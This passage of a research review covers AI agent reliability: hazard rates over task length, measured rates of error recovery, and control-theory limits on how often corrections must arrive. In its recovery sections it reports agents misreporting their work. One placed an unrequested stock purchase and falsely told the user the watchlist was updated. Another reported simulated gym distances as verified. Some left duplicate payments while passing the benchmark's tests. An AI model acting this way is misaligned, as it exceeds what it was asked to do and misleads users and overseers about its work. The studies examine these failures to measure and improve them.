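Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. A better fit alone would not have been decisive, because adding a parameter to a statistical model never makes its fit worse. Ord changed his mind, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), because k was significantly below 1 for every AI model. Newer AI models had a lower hazard than older ones at every point in a task, but it declined over the task in much the same way.

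The value of k makes a large difference away from the 50% point. The table shows what each shape implies for an agent, or a person, with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (typical agent) | k = 0.37 (humans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 8.7 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| Success on a 20-hour task | 25% | 35% | 41% |
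| Success on a 40-hour task | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A lower k means a lower success rate on short tasks and a higher one on long tasks. The figures in the top row go well beyond what the data can support, because people aren't given tasks as short as 0.4 seconds. METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer. Much useful work requires a 99% success rate, but Ord concludes that horizons at that level are deeply uncertain. METR doesn't report these horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

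If the hazard really falls within a task, an agent that has worked for a few hours without failing is less likely to fail in the next hour than one that has just started. By then it might understand the problem better or have built tests that catch its later mistakes. But the same curve could appear even if the hazard stayed constant within every task.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose half the tasks in a benchmark are easy and half are hard, with constant failure rates of 0.02 and 0.5 per hour. On very short tasks, the average rate is 0.26 per hour. By ten hours, almost every run on a hard task has failed, so nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks. The average rate therefore appears to have dropped to 0.024 per hour, even though the rate hasn't changed for any task.

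Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) works out how much it undermines the later conclusion. If tasks can vary in difficulty in any way, a Weibull curve with a fitted shape of 0.6 could come from tasks whose own shape is 0.6 or higher. The hazard within each task could therefore be falling, constant or rising. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, and the fitted shape was 0.53. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish these cases, because the curves are identical.

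The fitted shape sets a lower limit on the true one. β plays a similar role in METR's formula, where a value above 1 would mean that the hazard rises at some point within tasks. This can be checked from the two horizons that METR publishes, because β is above 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizons are 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of almost exactly a quarter, so β is close to 1.

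Tasks of similar length vary widely in difficulty. METR ran an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, several times on each task that takes people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human shape of 0.37 is open to the same objection, since both the people and the tasks varied, and it might have nothing to do with people being better at correcting themselves.

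### What repeated runs add

METR usually runs each agent six times per task, and the agreement between runs shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty for the agent, which the curve alone does not show. Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs at a certain task length. If every task has a 50% success rate, two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time. If the agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, both runs will succeed 50% of the time.

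Zhao uses this to estimate the shape within tasks:

1. Give each task a difficulty Z, which multiplies its hazard from start to finish. One run succeeds with probability e^(−Z·H(t)), where H(t) is the hazard that builds up over a task of length t when Z is 1.
2. Two independent runs of the task both succeed with probability e^(−2Z·H(t)).
3. A single run has the same chance on an equally difficult task that is long enough to double H.
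4. If the hazard has a Weibull shape k, that length is 2^(1/k)·t.

This is true for every task, so it is also true on average, provided long tasks have the same mix of Z as short ones. For example, we can compare the agent's chance of solving a 5-hour task twice in a row with its chance of solving a longer task once. With a constant hazard, the two chances are equal when the longer task is 10 hours long. With k = 0.6 they are equal at about 16 hours, and with k = 2 at about 7.

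The same calculation shows how much reliability an agent loses when it has to succeed repeatedly. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's runs, which found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, that length would be just over 4 hours, compared with 2.5 hours under a constant hazard. The agents are more consistent than a constant hazard would make them, which is only partly good for users, because a task that fails once will probably fail again.

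Zhao then applied the method to METR's two public sets of runs, which cover 170 and 228 tasks. The table shows how many models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes had an estimated k above 1 with 95% confidence.

| Comparison | 170-task data | 228-task data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

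This is the opposite of Hamilton's result. No model had a k clearly below 1 in any of the main analyses. But the estimates are imprecise and depend on the data. For GPT-5, k was about 3.7 in the smaller set and 2.2 in the larger one. The table's middle row is included because runs launched together may share a fault, such as an overloaded server, which would make them agree more often and raise k. The bottom row is harder to dismiss. With only the tasks that METR timed people on, the evidence from the larger set disappears, possibly because these tasks are a different mix or because errors in the human times affect the estimates.

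### The opening of a long task

Even perfect success rates from repeated runs can't always show whether an agent's hazard rises during a task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. If the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, the agent completes the second hour in only 67% of the runs that reach it, so its hazard has risen sharply. But if two-hour tasks are harder from the start, the agent might get through each hour 77% of the time, with no rise in hazard. Zhao proves that no statistical method can distinguish these cases using only results recorded at the end of a task, as long as those results are consistent with both.

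The assumption that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task may well be wrong for software. A 20-hour task probably comes with a bigger codebase and longer instructions than a 20-minute one, and the agent has to deal with them from its first step.

Zhao tested the assumption on a simpler problem. A model receives a starting number and two lists, a and b, and has to calculate

x(n) = a(n)·x(n−1) + b(n)

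for each step n. All the correct values are single digits. A 24-step problem is exactly the first 24 steps of the 48-step version, so a program can score the same steps in both. In four preregistered experiments, each with 100 new problems and eight runs per problem at each length, the models did worse on the shared steps when more steps followed.

| Experiment | Model and settings | Steps in the two versions | Drop in success on the shared steps (95% interval) |
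|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, temperature 1 | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B, recommended settings | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Another model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 points (26.0 to 36.7) |

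In the pilot, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem was 24 steps long, and in 573 of 800 when it was 48 steps long. With recommended settings, nearly all of the additional failures came late in those first 24 steps. In the replication, the failure rate for steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the problem ended at step 24 and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. The failure rate for the first six steps did not differ.

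Lengthening the lists lowered success rates more than asking for more values did. When Qwen3-8B received lists of 48 numbers but had to calculate only 24 values, its success rate fell by 11.5 points, although the longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt. Asking for all 48 values made little further difference. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the success rate by 16.9 points, and asking for more values lowered it by another 11.4. Some of that model's failures were runs that gave no readable answer, but the total drop would have been at least 22.8 points even if all of those runs had been right on the shared steps.

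Earlier wrong answers can't explain the drop, just as they can't explain the accuracy cliffs that Hou and colleagues found, because a run counts as a success only if it has no wrong answers. The drop also occurs when the steps don't depend on one another. When every step was a separate sum with all its numbers written out, doubling the number of sums still lowered performance by 3.6 points.

The hazard also rose within these runs. If the second half of a 48-step problem had been no harder than the first, the chance of completing the whole problem would have been about the square of the chance of completing half. In the pilot, it was about 50 percentage points lower. Both explanations of a steep decline were therefore true, and methods that use only final results combined their effects. For the replication with recommended settings, one such method gave an estimate of 7.5 for k, but 4.2 when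 applied within the 48-step runs.

Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short problem when the model was given the correct value at step 24 and asked for the rest as a new problem. This may have happened because the lists were shorter or because the old reasoning was no longer in the context.

These were small models doing an arithmetic exercise, so the size of the effect is little evidence of its size in a coding agent. But the results show that the assumption can fail badly, in a way that makes the hazard seem to rise faster than it does. The estimates from METR's runs could therefore be too high. Benchmark designers could check this by building tasks that begin the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a predetermined point.

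### Why horizons rise

Agents now complete much longer tasks than they did in 2025, whatever the shape of the curve. Several changes could have produced this increase, as the chain by Wang and colleagues shows. With the same numbers as before, the agent has a 50% horizon of about 153 steps. Each change below is made separately from that starting point.

| Change | New 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Error rate falls from 0.03 to 0.015 | 292 steps |
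| Recovery probability rises from 0.25 to 0.55 | 291 steps |
| Chance of permanent failure falls from 0.05 to 0.025 | 283 steps |

The agent that makes half as many mistakes and the one that recovers about twice as readily have success rates within half a percentage point of each other at every task length. That difference is far too small for METR to detect with a few hundred tasks. Smaller improvements in both would have the same effect.

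The horizon could also double with no change in any of these numbers, because METR measures task length in human hours rather than agent steps. METR notes that agents often write in one go what a person would write in several rounds, and have less to look up. If an agent learned to do an hour of human work in half as many steps, it would have half as many chances to make a mistake, and its horizon in hours would double even if each step were as risky as before. To find out which of these changes has happened, researchers have to examine the individual mistakes in the runs and what the agent did after each one.

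## How often agents recover in recorded runs

Several groups of researchers have counted how often agents corrected their mistakes in recorded runs. Their figures range from under 1% to 66%. The studies used different models, selected different kinds of mistakes and used different definitions of recovery.

### Mistakes that agents fix within a few steps

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the highest recovery rates. They built ReInBench, a set of 1,259 recorded runs in which agents used desktop programs and websites. Two language models independently searched each run for errors, and three researchers checked every annotation. The agents recovered without outside help from 725 of the 1,403 errors found. An error counted as recovered once the record showed that its effect was gone, even if the agent did not finish the task.

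In one run, an agent looking for a flight clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA" into it. The agent noticed at the next step and reopened the airline's website three steps later. Most recoveries were about as quick. The median was two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks, although the slowest recovery took 78 steps on desktop and 48 on the web. In 172 cases the agent recovered without any sign that it had noticed the error. For example, an agent might stop switching pointlessly between two product pages and choose the right product.

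| Model and tasks | Errors per run | Share recovered | Unrecovered errors per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, desktop | 1.93 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, desktop | 1.01 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5, desktop | 0.79 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5, web | 0.74 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from a larger share of its errors than Kimi K2.5 did, but it left slightly more errors unrepaired because it made more. On desktop tasks, all three models took a median of two steps to recover, so they differed more in how often they recovered than in how quickly. GPT-5 worked on different tasks through different software, so its lower recovery rate is weak evidence that it is worse at recovering.

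Duan and colleagues also compared recovery with task completion in 727 runs that contained errors. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error, 18.0% where they recovered from some and 20.6% where they recovered from none. One remaining error may be enough to fail a task, which would explain why partial recovery was no better than none. But a run with partial recovery must contain at least two errors, so the task may also have been harder. 40% of the fully recovered runs still failed, so the annotated errors don't account for every failure.

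An agent is less likely to correct every error in a run when it makes more of them. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) used a language model to judge every step that Qwen3-8B took on two benchmarks. On BFCL, which tests tool use, 16% of Qwen3-8B's steps were wrong. It recovered from 19% of those wrong steps and corrected every error in 18% of the runs that contained any. On τ²-bench, where the agent serves a simulated customer, 29% of its steps were wrong. It recovered from a similar 17% of them but corrected every error in only 3% of runs. If the model had an independent 17.5% chance of recovering from each error, it would correct everything in 17.5% of runs with one error but only 3% of runs with two.

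Recoveries may not be independent, however. In ReInBench, agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse a fix that worked earlier in the run. Another possible explanation is that some types of error are easy to fix, so an agent that has fixed one misplaced click will probably fix the next even if it learned nothing from the first.

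### Restarting agents just after a mistake

A misplaced click usually shows up on the next screen, but a tool that turns on roaming for the wrong phone line reports success, so the agent gets no sign of the error. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) focuses on errors like the roaming one, which change something in the environment.

Dokme and colleagues took 129 errors that ten open-weight models made on tasks in τ²-bench, BFCL and AppWorld, which simulates payment and other personal apps. They saved the state immediately after each error, then had 12 models continue from it with four levels of help. The table shows how often the models corrected the error and how often they achieved what the researchers call complete recovery.

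| Help | What the agent learns | GPT-6.1-sol: corrected | GPT-6.1-sol: complete recovery | All 12 models: corrected | All 12 models: complete recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 21% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Notice | An earlier action was a mistake | 21% | 15% | 2% | 2% |
| Location | Which action was the mistake | 27% | 16% | 2% | 2% |
| Repair guidance | What the action changed and, where a fix is known, how to undo it | 43% | 27% | 11% | 5% |

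GPT-6.1-sol, the best model, continued from only 75 of the 129 errors because the hosted models did not run on AppWorld. Telling most of the other models that there was an error, or where it was, made almost no difference.

An agent recovers completely only if it corrects the error, leaves other protected data intact and finishes the task. In customer service, it must also tell the customer about the mistake, follow the company's policy and make no false claims. With repair guidance, Llama-3.3-70B corrected 10 of 38 errors in customer service but did not recover completely in any case, because it never fulfilled the customer's original request.

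In AppWorld, 84 continuations passed the benchmark's own test of success, but 40 of them left the original error in place, including cases where a duplicate payment remained. A success rate would count these 40 the same as runs without errors.

With repair guidance, the agent corrected an error in 168 runs but later undid the correction in 18 of them. In a separate test, Dokme and colleagues repaired the error themselves before the agent continued, and the agent still undid the repair in 20 of 180 runs.

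### Irreversible mistakes

An agent may fail to correct an error because no correction exists. Before testing any model, Dokme and colleagues looked for a fix for each of the 129 errors. They carried out a working fix for 57 and proved from the software's code that 15 were unfixable. The other 57 remained uncertain. At every level of help, all the models failed to correct the 15 unfixable errors and 12 of the fixable ones. With repair guidance, GPT-6.1-sol fully recovered from 54% of the fixable errors it faced, twice its overall rate.

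They also examined 30 BFCL runs state by state to find when a fix stopped being possible. In nine runs, it became impossible as soon as the agent took the wrong action. In 14, it was still possible at the end of the run, and in seven they couldn't tell. In one of the nine, a user asked to add a company's stock to a watchlist. The agent had no tool for this, so it placed an order to buy the stock and told the user it had updated the watchlist. The software could cancel the order but not delete it from the records.

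Whether a mistake is irreversible depends partly on how strict the recovery target is. Dokme and colleagues required the order records to return to their original state, but a real customer might be satisfied with a cancelled order. A looser target would not help much if the agent had sent a payment to a stranger.

Zhao and colleagues describe a similar window in coding runs, with a median of one step between the decisive error and the point after which the agent never recovered. They based the window on what the agents did, so recovery may still have been possible after that point, as the run in the wrong folder showed.

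### Warnings that agents ignore

Even a silent error often leaves evidence in the record. Wang and colleagues, who proposed the chain with permanent failure, traced the error to its origin in 95 failed runs by teams of agents. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the mistaken belief or action before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it and continued anyway. One agent noted that its distances to several gyms were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

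In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, and the problem returned in another form. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have repeated it after a restore.

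Claude, a language model, did all of this annotation, and the study did not measure how often people would agree with its labels. People had previously marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of their mark in 59% of those runs. Some disagreement is natural because Claude was looking for the earliest cause.

A bigger limitation is that the sample contains only failed runs. An agent that reads the evidence and removes its error will often succeed, which excludes its run from the sample. So the study can't measure how often agents ignore warnings in general, and was unlikely to include many complete repairs. Some of the failures also weren't the agents' fault. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of the source collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the surrounding software printed a final answer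 that no agent had written.

Zhao and colleagues found visible signs of error in 74% of successful coding runs and 72% of failed ones, but agents responded to at least one sign in 92% of the successes and only 37% of the failures. This suggests that success depends more on whether the agent responds than on whether a sign appears. The gap in response rates probably overstates the difference, though, because responses in failed runs counted only if they came before the point of no return. The first visible sign in a failed run typically came around step 16, after the typical point of no return at step 12, so many agents had little chance to respond in time.

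### Visible and silent errors

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* provides the clearest comparison of visible and silent errors. In it, six models resumed their own failed desktop runs. Of the 619 failures, 118 came from execution errors, such as misclicks and typos, which usually show on the next screenshot. When restarted immediately after the error, the models recovered from 33 of these 118 (28%), but from only 15 of the other 501 (3%), which included misread information, bad plans and stopping too early. They recovered from none of the planning errors, because a bad plan can produce a series of screens that all look normal.

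The two hints helped with different kinds of errors. Telling the models that a mistake existed led to 15 more recoveries, 13 of them from misread information, perhaps because the models looked again at what they had read. Telling them where the mistake was led to another 23, 19 of them from planning errors. For the three strongest models, recovery across all restart points rose from 18% to 24% when they were told a mistake existed and to 37% when they were told where it was. The location helped more here than in SecondChance, possibly because the hint also named the type of mistake and the program in which it occurred.

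Silent errors also last longer, which gives them more time to affect later work. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a database agent that forgot to exclude deleted records from an intermediate table. Every later analysis used the table, so all the results were too high, but no command failed. This is an example of one of seven causes of failure in the paper's benchmark, HORIZON, which lengthens web, operating-system, database and robot tasks by adding subtasks.

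GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet did reasonably well on short HORIZON tasks, but their success rates fell sharply beyond a task length that differed between domains. A language model classified 72.5% of the failures as problems that arose during the run, including bad plans, misunderstood instructions and accumulated errors. The other 27.5% were classified as limited memory, forgotten instructions and false assumptions. These shares are rough, because one failure can have several causes and people checked the model's classifications on only 40 runs. The study didn't count recoveries, so the sharp drop could mean that agents recovered less often on long tasks or that they made more mistakes.

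### Why the rates differ

The table compares recovery without help in four of the studies.

| Study | Errors in the sample | What counts as recovery | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | All annotated errors, in successful and failed runs | The error's effect has gone | 33% to 66% |
| Li and Cai | All steps that a model judged wrong | A later step corrects the error | 19% |
| *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* | Decisive errors in failed runs | The agent completes the whole task | 0.4% to 24% |
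| Dokme and colleagues | Selected errors that changed the environment | The agent corrects the error, completes the task and meets the other requirements | 0% to 16% |

The two studies with the lowest recovery rates count a recovery only if the agent finishes the task, so later mistakes and lack of ability also lower their rates. They also contain fewer of the quick slips that agents fix easily. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* takes every error from a run in which the same model had already failed to recover once, which excludes most of the easy cases.

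Model strength also affects recovery, but measuring each model's recovery from its own errors can hide the effect. GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the desktop tasks from a clean start and Claude Opus 4.8 completed 69%, yet GPT 5.5 recovered slightly less often (22% compared with 24%). GPT 5.5 failed less often, so the errors it did make were probably harder to recover from. SecondChance avoids this problem by giving every model the same errors.

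To do that, however, it usually has to give a model a history that another model wrote. GPT-6.1-sol never continued from its own mistake. An inherited history could make recovery easier, because the new model may not share the misunderstanding that caused the error, or harder, because the new model has to work out what the first one was trying to do. Swapping histories made little difference when researchers inserted errors into written reasoning, but that may not hold for actions that have changed a database.

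### Why one recovery probability is not enough

In the two-state chain, an agent that is off track has the same probability of recovering at every step. The desktop results in ReInBench don't fit this well. If half of all errors disappeared within two steps, that probability would be about 0.29, and 97% of errors would be gone within ten steps. The agents never recovered from 45% of their errors. A probability of about 0.04 would leave 45% unrecovered after 20 steps, but the median recovery would then take about eight steps instead of the observed two. Errors near the end of a run leave less time for recovery, which could explain part of the mismatch.

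A mixture of easy and hard errors is a more natural explanation. Duan and colleagues trained a model to predict whether an agent would recover, using only the task and up to five steps ending at the error. Depending on the agent's model, the predictor flagged 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent never fixed, and about 70% of its flags were correct. If every error had the same chance of recovery, no predictor could do better than guessing.

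Averaging the recovery probabilities of visible and silent errors can greatly underestimate how much time an agent spends off track. Suppose an agent goes off track with probability 0.01 per step. Of its errors, 60% are visible, with a recovery probability of 0.4 per step, and 40% are silent, with a recovery probability of 0.01. The visible errors last 2.5 steps on average and the silent ones last 100, so the agent spends about 29% of its time off track. The average recovery probability for a new error is 0.244, and a two-state chain that uses this average predicts only 4%.

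With this mixture of errors, improving recovery from silent errors would help more than fixing visible errors faster. Fixing each visible error in one step would reduce the time off track only from 29.3% to 28.9%. Doubling the recovery probability for silent errors, from 0.01 to 0.02, would reduce it to about 18%.

The chance of recovery may also fall as an error ages. Recorded runs tend to exaggerate this, because agents fix the easy errors first and the old ones that remain are mostly hard. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* partly avoids the problem by restarting the same failed runs at several points after the error. Claude Opus 4.8 recovered 29% of the time immediately after the error, 22% after ten steps, 18% after 20 and never after 25. The last figure comes from only seven runs, so a true rate of 18% would still produce no recoveries about a quarter of the time. All six models together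 recovered in 5 of 247 runs after 20 steps and in none of 180 after 25, which makes a real drop more likely. By 25 steps after the error, the screenshot that showed the original mistake was no longer in the agent's context.

A more realistic chain would have separate states for visible, silent and irreversible errors, with a recovery probability that depends on the error's age. It would also allow corrected errors to return and several errors to exist at once, since an agent may fix one error and still fail the task because of another. None of these studies measured all the rates this chain would need for a single agent.

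## How much correction an error-amplifying system needs

An agent that doesn't notice its own mistakes depends on corrections from outside, such as a test result or a reviewer's comment. Control theory, the mathematics of feedback, has exact results on how often corrections must arrive and how much information they must contain when errors grow on their own. Most of these results require the system's equations to be known, so they apply only partly to agents.

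### How far apart checks can be

Suppose a check corrects a robot's position but leaves an error of size r. Each later step multiplies the error by a, so after n steps it is r·a^n. If the robot can tolerate an error of at most D, the number of steps before the next check must satisfy

n ≤ ln(D/r)/ln(a)

This is the formula for prediction time in a chaotic system, with the error left by the last correction as the initial error. The table gives the largest whole number of steps between checks.

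| D/r | a = 1.1 | a = 1.5 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 | 5 | 3 |
| 100 | 48 | 11 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 72 | 17 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 96 | 22 | 13 |

The interval grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of each correction. At a = 1.1, making each correction ten times more accurate adds about 24 steps. Reducing amplification can help more. When D/r is 100, lowering a from 1.1 to 1.05 extends the interval from 48 steps to 94.

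New errors shorten the interval. If each step also adds an error as large as r, the interval at a = 1.1 falls from 48 steps to 24. Even a correction that leaves no error would then extend it only to 25 steps. When a is 1 or less, only new errors limit the interval.

Some corrections remove a share of the error instead of leaving a fixed amount. If the error grows by a factor of a at each step, and a check every n steps multiplies it by q, the error shrinks from one check to the next only if q·a^n is below 1. A check that removes 90% of the error has q = 0.1. At a = 1.1, such checks can be 24 steps apart, but at 25 steps the error grows slightly from one check to the next.

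### Correcting a forecast with partial observations

Errors in a weather forecast keep growing, so forecasters regularly correct it with new observations, a method called data assimilation. A model moves the estimated state of the atmosphere forward in time, the forecaster shifts the estimate towards the latest observations, and the cycle repeats. Instruments never measure the whole atmosphere, so the method also has to correct variables that nobody observed.

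Hayden, Olson and Titi (2010), in *Discrete Data Assimilation in the Lorenz and 2D Navier–Stokes Equations*, prove that correcting one variable of the Lorenz equations can be enough to recover all three. They start a copy of the system from the wrong state and, at regular intervals, replace its x with the true x but leave its y and z alone. If the intervals are short enough, all three variables converge to the true trajectory.

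To see why, suppose that x is always exact, and let v and w be the errors in y and z. The Lorenz equations then give

v′ = −v − xw

w′ = xv − βw

The terms containing x cancel in the rate of change of v² + w², which leaves −2v² − 2βw². The combined error therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t), regardless of x. Although the full system amplifies errors, the errors in y and z shrink once x is correct.

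Observing z alone would not work, because reversing the signs of x and y turns any solution of the Lorenz equations into another solution with the same z. Even perfect measurements of z can't show which solution the system is following.

The proof guarantees convergence for intervals up to about 0.000129 time units. In simulations the copy converged at intervals as long as 0.175, over a thousand times longer. Hayden and colleagues also prove that, for two-dimensional fluid flow, a copy converges at any interval between measurements if the measurements are detailed enough. Measuring more often can make up for less detail, but only above a minimum resolution.

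Real measurements contain noise. In *Analysis of the 3DVAR Filter for the Partially Observed Lorenz '63 Model*, Law, Shukla and Stuart (2012) estimate x as a weighted average of the forecast and a noisy observation. In one simulation, an initial error of about 10 fell to about 1, the size of the noise, and stayed there. They prove a bound on the remaining error when the observations have a large enough weight. With that weight fixed, the bound grows as observations become more frequent, because each one adds noise.

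*Filter Accuracy For the Lorenz 96 Model* (Law, Sanz-Alonso and colleagues, 2014) studies a larger chaotic system with 60 variables arranged in a ring. The system has 19 positive Lyapunov exponents, so errors can grow in 19 independent directions. The paper proves that observing two out of every three variables is enough if the observations are frequent and the noise is small. In its simulations, much less observation was enough.

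| What the method observes | Average error |
|---|---|
| All 60 variables | 0.013 |
| 40 fixed variables | 0.011 |
| 36 fixed variables | 0.019 |
| 24 fixed variables | 0.057 |
| 9 changing combinations of variables | 0.014 |
| 7 changing combinations of variables | 0.225 |

The changing combinations were those in which errors would grow fastest before the next observation, recalculated each time from the equations. Measuring nine of these worked about as well as measuring everything. A method that also tracks how uncertain each part of the estimate is needed only about six. Measuring all 60 variables was slightly worse than measuring 40, probably because the extra measurements added noise. Recalculating the combinations would be impractical for a real weather model, and an agent has no equations to calculate them from.

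### A minimum rate of information

The measurements in these theorems are numbers with unlimited digits. Real messages are finite, and the data-rate theorem gives the least information they must contain. Consider a system

x(n+1) = a·x(n) + noise − u(n)

where u(n) is the correction. Suppose the controller, which chooses the correction, knows only that x lies in an interval of width W. One step later, the possible values cover a width of a·W. A message with M possible values lets the controller narrow this down to one of M parts, and at least one part must be a·W/M wide or wider. Unless M is greater than a, the uncertainty can't be sure to shrink. The messages must therefore carry more than log2(a) bits per step. An error that doubles at each step needs at least one bit per step, and slightly more if there is noise.

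The rule for checks that remove a share of the error is equivalent. The condition q·a^n < 1 is the same as log2(1/q)/n > log2(a), where the left side is the number of bits per step needed to reduce the uncertainty by a factor of 1/q every n steps.

Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, prove that if every message has the same number of possible values, the smallest number that works is the first whole number above a. For any a below 2, one bit per step is therefore enough. If the noise never exceeds B, that bit can simply be the sign of x:

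1. The controller knows that x is between −C and C.
2. The message says whether x is positive or negative.
3. The controller applies a correction of aC/2 in the opposite direction.
4. The next x is at most aC/2 + B from zero, and this becomes the new C.

After many steps, C settles at B/(1 − a/2). That is 2.2B when a = 1.1, 4B when a = 1.5 and 200B when a = 1.99. A message rate just above the minimum keeps the error bounded, but the bound can be very large.

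The scheme breaks down if a rare shock pushes x far outside the range, because every correction is then too small and the error keeps growing. Kostina and colleagues therefore add an occasional message reporting whether x is still within the range. If it isn't, the controller stops correcting and widens the range until it includes x again. An agent's checks can have a similar weakness if they all assume mistakes are small. For example, proofreading each page of a website would not reveal that the whole site is in the wrong folder.

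For a linear system with several variables, the minimum rate is the sum of log2|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues (|λ| greater than 1). An eigenvalue λ is the factor by which one step multiplies an error along a particular direction. With eigenvalues of 2, 1.5 and 0.5, the minimum is 1 + 0.58, or about 1.6 bits per step, because errors in the third direction shrink without correction. This result assumes the system's parameters are known. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) extends this line of work to systems with uncertain parameters.

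### Why robust estimates can need more

In *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, Kawan and Yüksel (2019) explain that one formula covers several goals in a linear system, such as reaching a point or staying inside a region, but these goals are different problems in a nonlinear system.

The minimum information rate for tracking a nonlinear system's state is its topological entropy. This is defined by counting the n-step trajectories that an observer could tell apart at a given resolution. The topological entropy is the growth per step in log2 of that count, in the limit of long trajectories and fine resolution. Since k bits can distinguish at most 2^k possibilities, an observer who receives fewer bits per step than the topological entropy will eventually confuse trajectories that are noticeably different.

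*On the relation between topological entropy and restoration entropy* (Kawan, 2018) compares two guarantees on estimation error. The weaker one keeps the error below a tolerance if the starting estimate is accurate enough, although the error may grow much larger than it was at the start. The minimum rate it requires, in bits per step, is the topological entropy. The stronger guarantee keeps the error within a fixed multiple of the initial error, and its minimum rate is the restoration entropy. Kawan proves that restoration entropy is larger than topological entropy for most systems in a well-understood chaotic class. In one example both are 1.39 bits per step, but adding a small ripple to the equations raises the restoration entropy without changing the topological entropy.

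The stronger guarantee needs a higher bit rate because it must cover the states where errors grow fastest, even if the system rarely visits them. *Remote state estimation problem* (Kawan, Matveev and Pogromsky, 2020) gives a formula for this rate based on the worst starting state. In the Lorenz equations, errors grow on average like e^(0.906t), or 1.3 bits per unit of time. At the resting point (0, 0, 0), they grow like e^(11.8t), so a guarantee that includes this point needs at least 17 bits per unit of time.

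Kawan and colleagues note that restoration entropy is also the minimum rate for an estimate whose error shrinks exponentially to zero, if no particular pace is required. Requiring a particular pace can raise the minimum. If errors double at each step but the estimate must become twice as accurate, every message must cut the uncertainty to a quarter, which takes two bits. In *Exponential state estimation, entropy and Lyapunov exponents*, Kawan (2016) shows that the minimum rate for a required pace can depend on how one measures distance. In one example, it rises from 1.4 to 2.2 bits per unit of time when one measures the distance between two states as the difference between their square roots.

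### Corrections that arrive late

A correction can also cause errors if it responds to an old state. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, models a group of agents whose verifier takes several steps to respond. In the simplest case, the error e changes according to

e(t+1) = e(t) − α·e(t−δ)

where α is the strength of the correction and δ is the delay in steps. With no delay, each step multiplies the error by 1 − α. The error fades if α is between 0 and 2, although it overshoots zero when α is above 1. With a delay, it fades only if α is below 2·sin(π/(4δ+2)).

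| Delay in steps | Strength at which correction becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 0.285 |
| 10 | 0.149 |

For example, suppose the error has been 1 for some time when corrections begin, with a strength of 0.5 and a delay of five steps. The error reaches zero at step 2. But the corrections keep responding to the old error of 1 until step 6, so the error falls to −2.25 at step 7. It then rises to about 4.6 by step 17, and the swings keep growing.

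Errors in this equation grow only if the corrections make them grow. If each step also multiplies the error by a factor a above 1, a choice of α can stabilize the system only if a is below 1 + 1/δ. For a delay of δ = 5 steps, a must be below 1.2.

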